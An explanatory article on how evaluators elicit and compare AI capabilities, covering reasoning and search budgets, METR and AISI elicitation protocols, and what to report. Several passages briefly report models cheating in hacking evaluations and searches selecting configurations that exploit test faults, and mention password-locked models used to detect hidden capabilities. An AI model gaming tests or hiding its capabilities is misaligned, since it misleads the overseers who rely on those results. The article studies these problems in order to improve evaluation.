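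For such a claim to be testable, evaluators must also say what result would have changed their conclusion. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticises OpenAI for leaving this out. OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of the four tests OpenAI reported, but OpenAI did not explain why this fell short of the danger level.

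A claim that a system lacks a capability within a stated budget also goes out of date as methods improve and computing gets cheaper. Redwood Research suggests testing the model under fixed conditions and repeating the tests as conditions change. Repeating the tests helps only while the developer can still withdraw the model.

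## How much do measured capabilities rise when evaluators spend more?

Spending more on a test can raise a model's score a lot or not at all, depending on how the extra budget is used and what was limiting the score. In one recent experiment, letting a model reason before it answered raised its score a great deal with one prompt and hardly at all with another. In another, doubling the number of web searches lowered one model's score by 1 point and raised another's by 4. Published results often omit such settings, so readers can't judge how much a larger budget would have added.

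### An early estimate in training compute

In 2023 Davidson and colleagues estimated that techniques applied after training, such as better prompts, tools and scaffolds, improve capabilities about as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. The AI Security Institute gives the same range when it explains why evaluators need to work on elicitation.

Suppose a scaffold raises a model's score from 40% to 50%. If the model would have needed five times as much training compute to reach 50% without the scaffold, the scaffold is equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute. Measuring gains in equivalent training compute allows comparisons between very different techniques, such as a web browser and a better prompt, even when researchers tested them on different tasks.

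However, nobody can work out the gain in points from the multiple alone. Five times as much compute may lower the loss by only about 8%, and 20 times as much by 14%, according to the rule for loss and compute that Qiu and colleagues used to check optimiser speedups. On a benchmark where extra training compute barely helps, even a small gain would count as a huge multiple. The estimate also predates reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, so it leaves out a setting that now matters a lot. Some newer experiments change one setting at a time and report the change in score, which is easier to interpret.

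### Letting the model reason

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model can detect when such notes omit something. The researchers took complete notes, removed one fact from each, and asked the model to score both versions against a transcript of the consultation. Their main measure is how often the model gave the incomplete note the lower score, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 0.5.

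At first the model had to answer without reasoning, in at most 1,024 tokens, because deployed systems often have tight limits on cost and time. Under these limits, Fox and colleagues searched for a better prompt with GEPA, the prompt-writing program that Hu and Tang also tested. The most promising prompt was an instruction to list the facts in the transcript and then check the notes for each one. With this prompt, the model scored 0.546 on 131 pairs of notes that the search had not used, little better than guessing. With the same prompt, a high reasoning setting and a limit of 12,000 tokens, its score rose to 0.669.

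The model's budget was probably too small for it to follow the instructions the first time. Another of the team's methods found about 39 facts per consultation, a long list to work through without reasoning. GEPA had found a workable strategy but tested it on too small a budget, and nothing in the search results revealed the problem.

Fox and colleagues gave three other prompts the same extra reasoning.

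| Prompt | No reasoning | High reasoning | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request to check the notes | 0.570 | 0.670 | +0.101 (0.048 to 0.153) |
| Plain request plus a list of the facts | 0.634 | 0.699 | +0.065 (−0.016 to 0.145) |
| Detailed prompt written by hand, with eight examples | 0.635 | 0.649 | +0.013 (−0.047 to 0.071) |
| Prompt evolved by GEPA | 0.546 | 0.669 | +0.123 (0.059 to 0.189) |

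The evolved prompt was the worst of the four without reasoning, well behind the hand-written one. With reasoning, it was slightly ahead of the hand-written one, but by too little to be reliable. An evaluator who compared the prompts only at the lower budget, without reasoning, would have rejected the evolved one.

With reasoning switched on, the plain request did as well as the evolved prompt by this measure. The evolved prompt was more practical because it gave almost all complete notes exactly 10 out of 10, so a clinic could recheck any note that scored lower. On a larger set of notes, single runs with this rule caught 39% to 41% of the incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of the complete ones. Without reasoning, the same prompt caught at most 7.7% at a false-alarm rate of 10% or less. But Fox and colleagues chose the rule after seeing some of the scores, and it failed on notes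 from commercial scribes, where only 56% of the notes with no known error scored 10. A clinic would therefore have to set its own threshold.

The gains from different kinds of help overlapped. Compared with a plain request, giving the model a list of facts raised the score by 0.064, and reasoning raised it by 0.101. Together they raised it by 0.129, less than the 0.165 sum of the separate gains. An evaluator therefore can't predict the combined effect of several improvements by adding up results from separate experiments.

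Changing the structure of the task helped more than reasoning did. The team's best method on this measure first extracted the facts from the transcript, then checked each one separately to see whether it was in the notes. It scored 0.786 with no reasoning in the checking step. The plain request with both a fact list and high reasoning scored 0.699 and cost about three times as much per note as that checking step.

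Reasoning did not help with some failures. When the notes mentioned the missing fact again elsewhere, all four prompts stayed close to 0.5 even at the high reasoning setting.

These results are good evidence that a small reasoning budget can hide what a prompt can do. The size of the effect is less certain, because several of the scores come from a single run and the table covers one model on one task. Fox and colleagues also didn't repeat the GEPA search with reasoning switched on, which might have found a prompt that beat the plain request.

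### More searches or a better search tool

Evaluators can spend more on an agent that answers questions from the web by allowing it more searches. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tried this in *K-BROWSECOMP* with questions that require information from several Korean web pages. One asks for the thirteenth poem in a poet's tenth collection, and identifies the poet only through a question in a 2018 school exam. The standard limit was 10 searches per question. On a sample of 100 questions, they also tested two models with a limit of 20, and with a different search engine.

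| Model | Perplexity, 10 searches | Perplexity, 20 searches | Exa, 10 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 29% | 28% | 17% |
| K-EXAONE-236B-A23B | 12% | 16% | 15% |

Doubling the search limit made little difference to either model, while changing the search engine lowered Gemma's score by 12 points. With only 100 questions, each score has a standard error of 3 to 5 points, so the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from more searches, but a large benefit is unlikely for these two models.

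This may be because the agents often found relevant pages and then lost track of what they were looking for, as records of their searches show. On a question about a song from a television drama, one agent settled on the wrong drama early and then looked only for evidence that fitted it, so more searches were unlikely to correct the mistake.

Stronger models might make better use of a higher limit, but Lee and colleagues tested only these two with 20 searches. On the 300 questions written by people, GPT-5.5 averaged 9.2 searches when it was wrong and 7.1 when it was right. It was often close to the limit when it failed, which could mean it needed more searches or just that hard questions take longer. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern doesn't show whether 10 searches are enough.

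The 10-search limit also complicates one of Lee and colleagues' main comparisons. They contrast GPT-5.5's score of 45.7% on these 300 questions with its reported 84.4% on BrowseComp, the benchmark that inspired theirs. They did not rerun BrowseComp with the same agent and search limit, so some of the 39-point difference may come from the set-up rather than the Korean material.

The quality of the search tool had a much clearer effect in a test on a fixed collection of documents. In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave the same agents different search tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 45.1% of questions correctly with BM25, an older tool that matches words, and 64.7% with a newer one that matches meaning. The same change raised the score of GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker model, from 22.7% to 38.1%.

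When the researchers translated the supporting documents into other languages, DeepSeek's average number of searches rose from 28.5 to 34.9 per question, but its accuracy fell from 64.7% to 42.3%. The agent searched more because the task had become harder, and the extra searches did not make up for the added difficulty.

Lu and colleagues also gave some of the agents all the supporting documents directly, so they didn't have to search. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on the original English documents rose from 38.1% to 94.7%. Finding the documents is part of the task, so 94.7% is not a fair measure of what the model can do alone. But it shows that the model lost far more accuracy to poor search results than to poor reasoning about the documents, so it made sense to spend money on a better search tool.

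### How often researchers report their settings

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined how often academic researchers report the settings they used when testing language models. It covered 18,574 papers in medicine, law, programming, education, science and other fields. A language model read the abstracts and the full text of about a quarter of the papers. The table shows how often the full texts reported each setting, counting only papers to which that setting applied.

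| Information | Share of papers that gave it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off | 21.2% |
| When the test took place | 18.4% |
| Whether the model could use tools | 5.6% |
| All the settings that applied to the model | 1.2% |

Of 524 papers on models with a reasoning mode, 111 (21.2%) reported whether it was on. For the rest, a reader can't tell whether a low score is due to the model or to reasoning mode being off. Reporting is improving slowly. The share of papers that gave every relevant setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in early 2026.

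Researchers may have switched reasoning on and forgotten to mention it, so an unreported setting doesn't prove that they ran a poor test. Full reporting doesn't prove that a test was good either, since researchers can describe a bad prompt accurately.

### How old the tested models are

Gringras and Salahshoor also measured how far the tested models were behind the best ones available. They used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and sets GPT-5 at 150. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the strongest model tested from that of the best model publicly available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which they could calculate one. They estimate that a new generation of models adds about 12 points, so the strongest model in the typical paper was almost a generation behind.

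That figure depends heavily on a guess about test dates. When researchers didn't give a date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The best available models were improving by about 12.5 points a year, so the median gap rises from 3.83 points if these tests took place a year before publication to 14.84 points if they took place on the day of publication.

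Among the 746 papers that stated a usable test date, the median gap between the tested model and the best available one was only 3.52 points. Researchers who record the date may also be more careful to use a recent model, which would make these papers unrepresentative, or many of the other tests may have taken place more than 180 days before publication. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. There is strong evidence that researchers tend to test weaker models than the best available, but the typical gap could be anywhere from about 3 to 15 points.

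A gap on the index also doesn't necessarily mean that a paper underestimated what AI can do. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun the tests with newer models, so they can't say which conclusions would change. If old models were a major reason for pessimistic findings, papers with negative conclusions would be expected to have larger gaps, but Gringras and Salahshoor found no clear difference.

The larger problem may be how researchers describe their results. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI or language models in general, even though the papers tested particular models with particular settings. Someone reading only the abstract might take a result from a cheap model with no tools as a finding about AI as a whole.

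To illustrate how several weak settings might combine, Gringras and Salahshoor start from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and multiply it by nine factors, one for each downgrade, to reach 9.9%. This is not a measured elicitation gap. Only three of the nine factors are direct measurements on the same test, and each of those compares two different models as well as two settings. The factor for a weaker scaffold, for instance, compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Multiplying the factors also assumes that their effects are independent, but the gains overlapped in the experiment with clinical notes. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge these weaknesses.

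Their proposed remedy is VERSIO-AI, a checklist of 13 items for researchers who publish a model's test results. They single out three items as the core:

- the exact version of the model
- the range of AI systems that the conclusion is meant to cover
- whether reasoning was on, if the model has that option

They estimate that this would take about two sentences in most papers. It would be an easy improvement, but a researcher could report all three and still leave out how many prompts they tried or how much they spent on each question.

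### The Remote Labor Index

Companies' own results can be just as hard to interpret. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work. An agent's score is the share of projects it completes to the standard expected of a human professional.

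When the index began in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.17% with the Claude Cowork scaffold. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

The Center had also improved the scaffold for that round. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes agents with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. Because the models and the scaffold changed at the same time, the rise from 4.17% to 15.8% doesn't show how much each contributed. Running Opus 4.6 again with the new scaffold would help separate their effects.

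The models in that round also had different spending limits. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, the cap was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two because Fable 5 charged more per token. If its tokens cost three times as much, the caps allowed roughly equal amounts of text, but a customer with $50 per project would get less out of Fable 5 than its score suggests.

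In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored much higher. The table below comes from Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, except for the number of projects, which follows from the percentages.

| Model | Score | Projects out of 240 | Effort setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | High |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | Highest available |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 | Highest available |
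| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 | Highest available |

The effort setting controls how much work a model does before answering. According to a note under Anthropic's table, each model ran at its highest available effort unless the table gives another level. The table lists Fable 5.2 at "High effort" on this test, so it ran below its maximum. On a programming test, the table lists the same model at "Xhigh effort", apparently as another exception, which suggests there are at least two levels above High.

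Fable 5.2 therefore got the best score at a nominally lower effort setting than its rivals. But each company defines its own effort levels, and High on one model may use more tokens than the maximum on another. Anthropic also advertises that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are copies of a model working on parts of a task. If the scaffold allowed subagents, a single attempt at a project could have used far more compute than the effort setting indicates.

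The table doesn't list the scaffold, time limit or spending cap for any of the four models, and Anthropic refers readers to the system card for its methods. From the table alone, a reader can't tell whether all four had the same tools or whether an agent checked their work, as one did in the Center's mid-2026 round.

Luck probably doesn't explain Fable 5.2's 20-point lead on the Remote Labor Index. With 240 projects, a score of 41.3% has a standard error of about 3 points. Even if Anthropic had tried four equally good effort levels and published the best result, that selection would have raised the score by only about 3 points on average. Fable 5.2 also beats Opus 5.5 on most of the other tests, including a robotics simulation (64.9% against 39.4%). It is very probably the stronger model, but a difference in scaffolds or spending could account for part of its lead. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra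 are one project apart, which is too small a difference to rank them.

A business deciding whether to use Fable 5.2 for this kind of work would also want to know the cost per project. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. The table doesn't show how many tokens a project took, so the business would have to run some projects itself to work out the cost.

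## How can evaluators match search budgets?

How much search an evaluation needs depends on its purpose. To rank two systems, evaluators should search equally hard on both. To estimate the most one system can do, they should search as hard as they can and add a safety margin. To predict what a particular user will get out of a system, they should use the same search budget as that user. Governments and testing organisations have published advice on how to run such searches, but the advice largely leaves the amount of search to evaluators' judgement.

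### Choosing a budget for each aim

A company comparing how well two models fix software could give both the same prompt. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry group of AI developers, lists consistent prompting among the good practices for comparing models. A shared prompt stops evaluators from deliberately favoring one model, but it may happen to suit one better. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. Equal search avoids this problem because evaluators make the same number of attempts to find a good prompt for each model, then use the best one found for each. With either method, both models have to be graded the same way.

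Evaluators who rank systems should also fix the budget in advance. If they can stop whenever they like, they may stop when the system they expected to win is ahead. The network describes preregistration as best practice. In preregistration, researchers agree on their experiments before they start testing a model.

When testing for dangerous capabilities, evaluators need to search at least as hard as the people who might misuse the model. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to keep versions of a model with fewer safety restrictions for these tests, because safety training can hide capabilities that even attackers with few resources could bring out. The search space matters as well as the budget. An attacker might combine two models with different strengths, and testing each model alone would miss what they can do together.

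The forum also recommends adding a margin for techniques that people discover after release, or giving the result an expiry date. Suppose a model scores 45% after a thorough search, the danger threshold is 60%, and better scaffolds added up to 12 points to similar models in their first six months. The evaluators could add 12 points, get 57%, and treat the result as valid for six months. The margin's accuracy depends on how comparable the earlier models are. The forum thinks past gains may be a reasonable guide for a model that is a small step up from its predecessors, but that a larger jump may require more experiments.

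To find out what a particular group of users can do, evaluators can recruit people like them. Human uplift studies compare people who have an AI system with people who have only ordinary resources, such as internet search. Participants write their own prompts, so the search budget is whatever they manage in the time allowed. The result can therefore depend on how much practice they have had with the model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced draft guidance on these studies from the US standards agency, which is taking comments until 22 February 2027. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.)

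### METR's guidelines, step by step

METR's 2024 guidelines are for estimating a ceiling on a model's performance. METR wanted test scores to reflect what people could plausibly get from the model with moderate further work, without evaluators having to do all of that work themselves.

The evaluators start with basic elicitation. They fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, and they give it the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the model needs a command line, room to reason, and a way to handle tasks too long to process at once. If the evaluators have several versions of the model or scaffold, they use the one that performs best.

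They then run the model on the development tasks and sort its failures by how easily more elicitation would fix them.

| Kind of failure | Example | On development tasks | On test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The agent's software cuts off the task instructions | Fix it | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Make an honest effort to fix it | Leave it as a failure |
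| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Try to fix it without overfitting | Leave it as a failure, or treat it as spurious |

A careful person without specialist knowledge can spot and correct a spurious failure, and the same failure tends to recur in the same form. METR counts refusals on ethical grounds as spurious failures, because a small amount of fine-tuning will probably remove them.

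A model's score can change considerably depending on how evaluators treat spurious failures on the test set. Suppose a model passes 30 of 100 test tasks, and 12 of its failures are spurious. If the evaluators count all 12 as successes, the model scores 42%. If they fix the causes and rerun those tasks, and the model passes them at the same rate as the other 88, it gains about 4 tasks and scores 34%. Counting the failures as successes is quicker and more likely to overestimate the model than to underestimate it, which is the safer error in a test for dangerous capabilities. For ranking systems, rerunning is fairer, and both systems need the same treatment.

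METR's stopping rule requires evaluators to deal with every spurious failure on the development tasks. They must also deal with either all the major types of failure or, if new types keep appearing, the five most important ones. The rule is based on causes of failure instead of hours or trials, so two teams could both follow it and use very different numbers of each, which makes it unsuitable for matching budgets in a ranking. Evaluators can also stop while they are still finding problems to fix, so they need a safety margin even if they follow the rule exactly.

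The guidelines include several checks on the evaluators. They should first try the whole procedure on a well-known model, and METR also suggests testing it on a password-locked model. Success rates should fall as tasks get harder, and a low success rate on easy tasks may be a sign of poor elicitation. If the evaluators' decisions about which runs to exclude or repeat make the total score much lower, METR treats this as evidence that they are gaming the test. An outside reviewer can read the transcripts to check whether the evaluators classified the failures properly.

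At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough. They don't have to rule out every improvement. METR accepts that another team trying 100 strategies might find one that gives a large gain within a week. Ideally, another team would later test this declaration by trying to beat the score.

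METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it wrote the guidelines, which is partly why it called them informed guesses. It also had not tested whether failures fall naturally into these three groups. The distinction between a real failure and a trade-off looks especially hard to apply, because it depends on whether a fix would cause problems on other tasks that the evaluators may never run.

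### The UK protocol and international advice

The AI Security Institute wrote its protocol because elicitation methods were inconsistent and often didn't transfer from one model or task to another. It spent two months standardising how its teams run elicitation experiments. The institute treats elicitation more like a scientific experiment, while METR's guidelines concentrate on diagnosing failures. Researchers choose a suitable baseline and type of analysis, and run a pilot study. They also work through prompting techniques that might help and check that the model is using its tools properly.

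The institute's researchers report unsuccessful experiments as well as successful ones. The institute does this to avoid repeating work, but the records also help show how large each search was.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks for exploring how the model behaves, 70–80% for tuning the configuration, and 20–30% for the final score. Evaluators should record every setting they try, which ones they discard, and why they choose the final one.

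The percentages are only a starting point, and they can leave too few tasks for a precise result. If evaluators use 100 of 400 tasks for the final test, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With 300 tasks, the margin is just under 6 points. The network says that the number of tasks in the tuning set usually matters more than its share of the total, so evaluators with plenty of tasks can keep a larger share for the final test.

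The network also warns that two companies hosting the same model may run it differently. One may limit how much text the model can read at once, or store its weights less precisely to save memory. Equal search budgets can't correct for these differences. The network suggests using the exploratory tasks to check that the model performs about as well as its developer reported, and investigating any large difference before using the rest of the budget.

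### What governments require

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the strongest official elicitation requirements for AI companies, including a standard of state-of-the-art elicitation. According to the international network, its safety and security chapter also requires evaluations to have internal validity (the test supports the conclusion that evaluators draw from it), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (other people can repeat it). A searched result is difficult to reproduce without a record of the search, so the reproducibility requirement gives companies a reason to keep one.

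"State of the art" is a standard of quality that usefully rises as methods improve, but it doesn't specify an amount of search, so it gives a company little help in deciding whether to stop after 50 configurations or 500. Signing the Code of Practice is also optional. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can show they comply with the EU's AI law in other ways, and that the European Commission would be able to enforce the rules from August 2026.

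American guidance is voluntary, including the draft that NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced in January 2026 for people who run or read automatically scored tests. The international network drew on this draft when it advised that evaluations should be comparable, reflect real use and keep costs under control. Controlling costs conflicts with the other two aims, because tuning each model separately takes more runs than giving them all one prompt.

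Less is known about how the US government tests models for dangerous capabilities. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had completed a framework for measuring how well advanced American models can hack. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration had still not published it on 10 September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials then declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. Without those documents, outsiders can't check how much elicitation the framework calls for or whether every company's models get the same amount.

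### A worked comparison

Suppose a team has spent months refining a scaffold for an old model, and the model now passes 46% of tasks. A new model passes 40% with a default prompt. Because the old model has had far more tuning, the team wants to know whether the new model would overtake it with a modest amount of search.

The team has 400 tasks and sets aside 100 for development and 300 for the final test. A search program draws 50 random variations of each model's starting configuration, using the same list of permitted changes and the same limits on tools and tokens for every model. The team scores every variation on the development tasks. For each model, it notes the best of the first 10 variations and the best of all 50, then scores these two and the starting configuration once on the test tasks.

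The result depends on how much the variations differ. Suppose variations of the old model's scaffold average 46% true accuracy with a standard deviation of 2 points, because months of work have left little room for improvement. Variations of the new model's prompt average 40% with a standard deviation of 6 points. If the development scores have independent random errors, Hu and Tang's formula for the genuine part of a winner's lead gives the expected accuracy on the test tasks.

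| Configurations tried | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.0% | 40.0% |
| 10 | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| 50 | 47.7% | 50.5% |

These are points on two budget curves that cross at about ten configurations. The old model's curve is nearly flat, while the new model's is still rising at 50 configurations. At that point, the old model's winner would score about 58.1% on the development tasks and the new model's about 57.4%. On these scores alone, the old model would seem slightly ahead, because more of its apparent gain would be luck. It would really be almost 3 points behind.

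The old model is the better choice for someone who already has its scaffold and no time for tuning, but someone who can try 50 configurations should expect to do better with the new one. Either figure could rise with further search, particularly the new model's, so a safety evaluator would want a longer search that includes fine-tuning. The comparison shows what each model gains from the same amount of further work. It doesn't equalise the total search, because it leaves out the months already spent on the old scaffold.

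One run of this experiment wouldn't be enough to rank the models with confidence. If the models disagree on a fifth of the test tasks, the gap between their scores has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Luck in the search adds more uncertainty, because another 50 random variations would produce a different winner. For the new model, the winner's true accuracy would typically differ from the average by about 4 points. With both sources of uncertainty, the new model would score lower after 50 configurations about three times in ten, even though it is better on average. Running each search five times and averaging the results would reduce that chance to about two in ten. Reducing it much further would take more test tasks.

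The team should read some of the winner's transcripts before accepting it, because a search that rewards high scores can select configurations that exploit faults in the test. This problem is common, and in July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported finding models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. The international network suggests turning off internet access where the task doesn't need it and using a language model to scan transcripts for cheating when there are too many to read.

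### Is an equal budget fair?

Giving every system the same number of trials favours systems with few settings. Fifty trials might cover most of the useful options for a single prompt, but only a small fraction of those for an agent with several tools, a memory system and subagents. Matching spending instead usually makes this worse, because each trial of the agent costs more.

The result is still correct for a user who can run only 50 trials, but it doesn't measure the complicated agent's potential. To measure that, evaluators can extend both searches until further trials barely improve the scores. They could also let each developer supply a recommended range of settings, as Teja S and colleagues proposed for optimisers. Giving the complicated agent more trials is reasonable too, as long as evaluators also report scores at equal budgets.

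A team that puts a new model into an inherited scaffold may underestimate the model. Developers often build scaffolds around an older model's weaknesses, for example by adding reminders and extra checks that a newer model doesn't need. Gideoni and colleagues suspected a similar mismatch with ShinkaEvolve's expert prompt.

In the worked comparison, the team could test for this by giving each model both starting points. Of each model's 50 configurations, 25 would be variations of the old scaffold and 25 would be variations of the default prompt. The team should also score the old model with the default prompt. If it passed 34% of tasks, the months of refinement would have added 12 points, and the new model's 40% would be a 6-point improvement with minimal tuning on both sides.

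The same output limit can also affect models very differently. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, gave three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models 150 mathematics questions, with reasoning mode off and a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. The Qwen models ran out of tokens before giving a final answer in 49 of 450 attempts (10.9%), compared with 5 of 300 (1.7%) for the DeepSeek models. None of the models ran out of tokens on 150 multiple-choice questions from a different benchmark.

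When Yang and Hou raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, the DeepSeek models gave a final answer in all five of those cases, and three were right. Yang and Hou did not rerun the Qwen models on mathematics with the higher limit, so it is unclear how many points those models lost because of the lower one.

The grading also changed the ranking. With the lower limit, an automatic scorer put Qwen 7.9 points ahead. After three language models rechecked answers the scorer might have wrongly rejected, DeepSeek led by 6.9 points. Yang and Hou caution that they rechecked a larger share of DeepSeek's failures than of Qwen's, but this can explain very little of the reversal, because all but four of the unchecked Qwen failures had run out of tokens without a final answer. If those four were correct, DeepSeek would still lead by 6.0 points. The larger uncertainty is whether the three language models graded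 accurately, since no person checked their decisions.

The output limit may account for most of DeepSeek's remaining lead. With a higher limit, three of DeepSeek's five unfinished answers turned out to be right. If the same proportion of Qwen's unfinished answers were also right, the lead would shrink from 6.9 points to 1.4, though five answers are far too few to establish that proportion.

A company that pays by the token might reasonably prefer a model that answers briefly, so a tight token limit is a fair part of its test. Evaluators who want to know what a model can do should raise the limit until it cuts off few answers. Both should report how many answers were unfinished, because needing more tokens is different from getting the answer wrong.

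In mid-2026 AISI reported that raising the cap on an agent's compute changed its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it could solve, and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. The apparent rate of improvement could change if newer models make better use of extra compute, because a fixed cap would then limit them more than it limits older models. Evaluators comparing models from different years should therefore test them at several caps.

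### Controlling the cost of agents

Agents can spend very different amounts on the same task, so ranking them by accuracy alone may favor the one that spends most. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, to compare several elaborate agents with simple strategies, such as asking the model again when its program failed the example tests. The best simple strategy was about as accurate as the best agent, while one of the elaborate agents cost more than 50 times as much to run.

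"AI Agents That Matter" recommends plotting accuracy against cost and looking for systems that no other system beats on both. It also separates the cost of searching for a design from the cost of running it, and points out that spending more on the search can reduce the running cost. One experiment searched for settings that would make a question-answering system cheaper to run without making it less accurate, and cut its running cost by roughly half.

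The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (Kapoor et al., 2025) applies the same approach on a larger scale. Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs, costing about $40,000 in total. They used the same software for every test, which removed some of the differences that make published agent scores hard to compare. In most of their comparisons, higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy, so using more compute on each task doesn't always help. The models are now old, and newer ones may respond differently.

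A chart of accuracy against running cost still leaves out the search, so a complete comparison needs the cost of tuning as well.

The worked comparison needs 5,000 development runs and 900 test runs for each of the two models, or 11,800 in total. At the leaderboard's average of about $1.84 per run, that would cost roughly $22,000. Running each search five times would raise the total to 56,600 runs and the cost to roughly $104,000. Many evaluators can't afford this, and the international network says it is still an open question which practices they should prioritise.

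Evaluators can save money by stopping tests early on configurations that are clearly poor. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that runs a test until the estimate is precise enough. If evaluators use such a tool to rank two systems, they should apply the same stopping rule to both. The number of runs may then differ, so they should report it for each system.

### What to report

Most of this information takes little space. The Frontier Lag checklist already asks for the model version and reasoning setting, but a reader also needs to know how the evaluators chose the configuration. A short report on the search would include:

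- whether the aim was to rank systems, estimate a ceiling or predict what a particular user would get
- each system's starting configuration, and any earlier work on it that the budget leaves out
- the search method and the range of settings it could reach
- the number of configurations tried for each system, with the compute, money and staff hours they took
- the number of development and test tasks, and how many times the evaluators used the test set
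- the limits on tokens, time and tools, and the share of attempts that ran into them
- any failures that the evaluators fixed, reran or counted as successes on the test set
- the test score before the search, partway through and at the end, with margins of error
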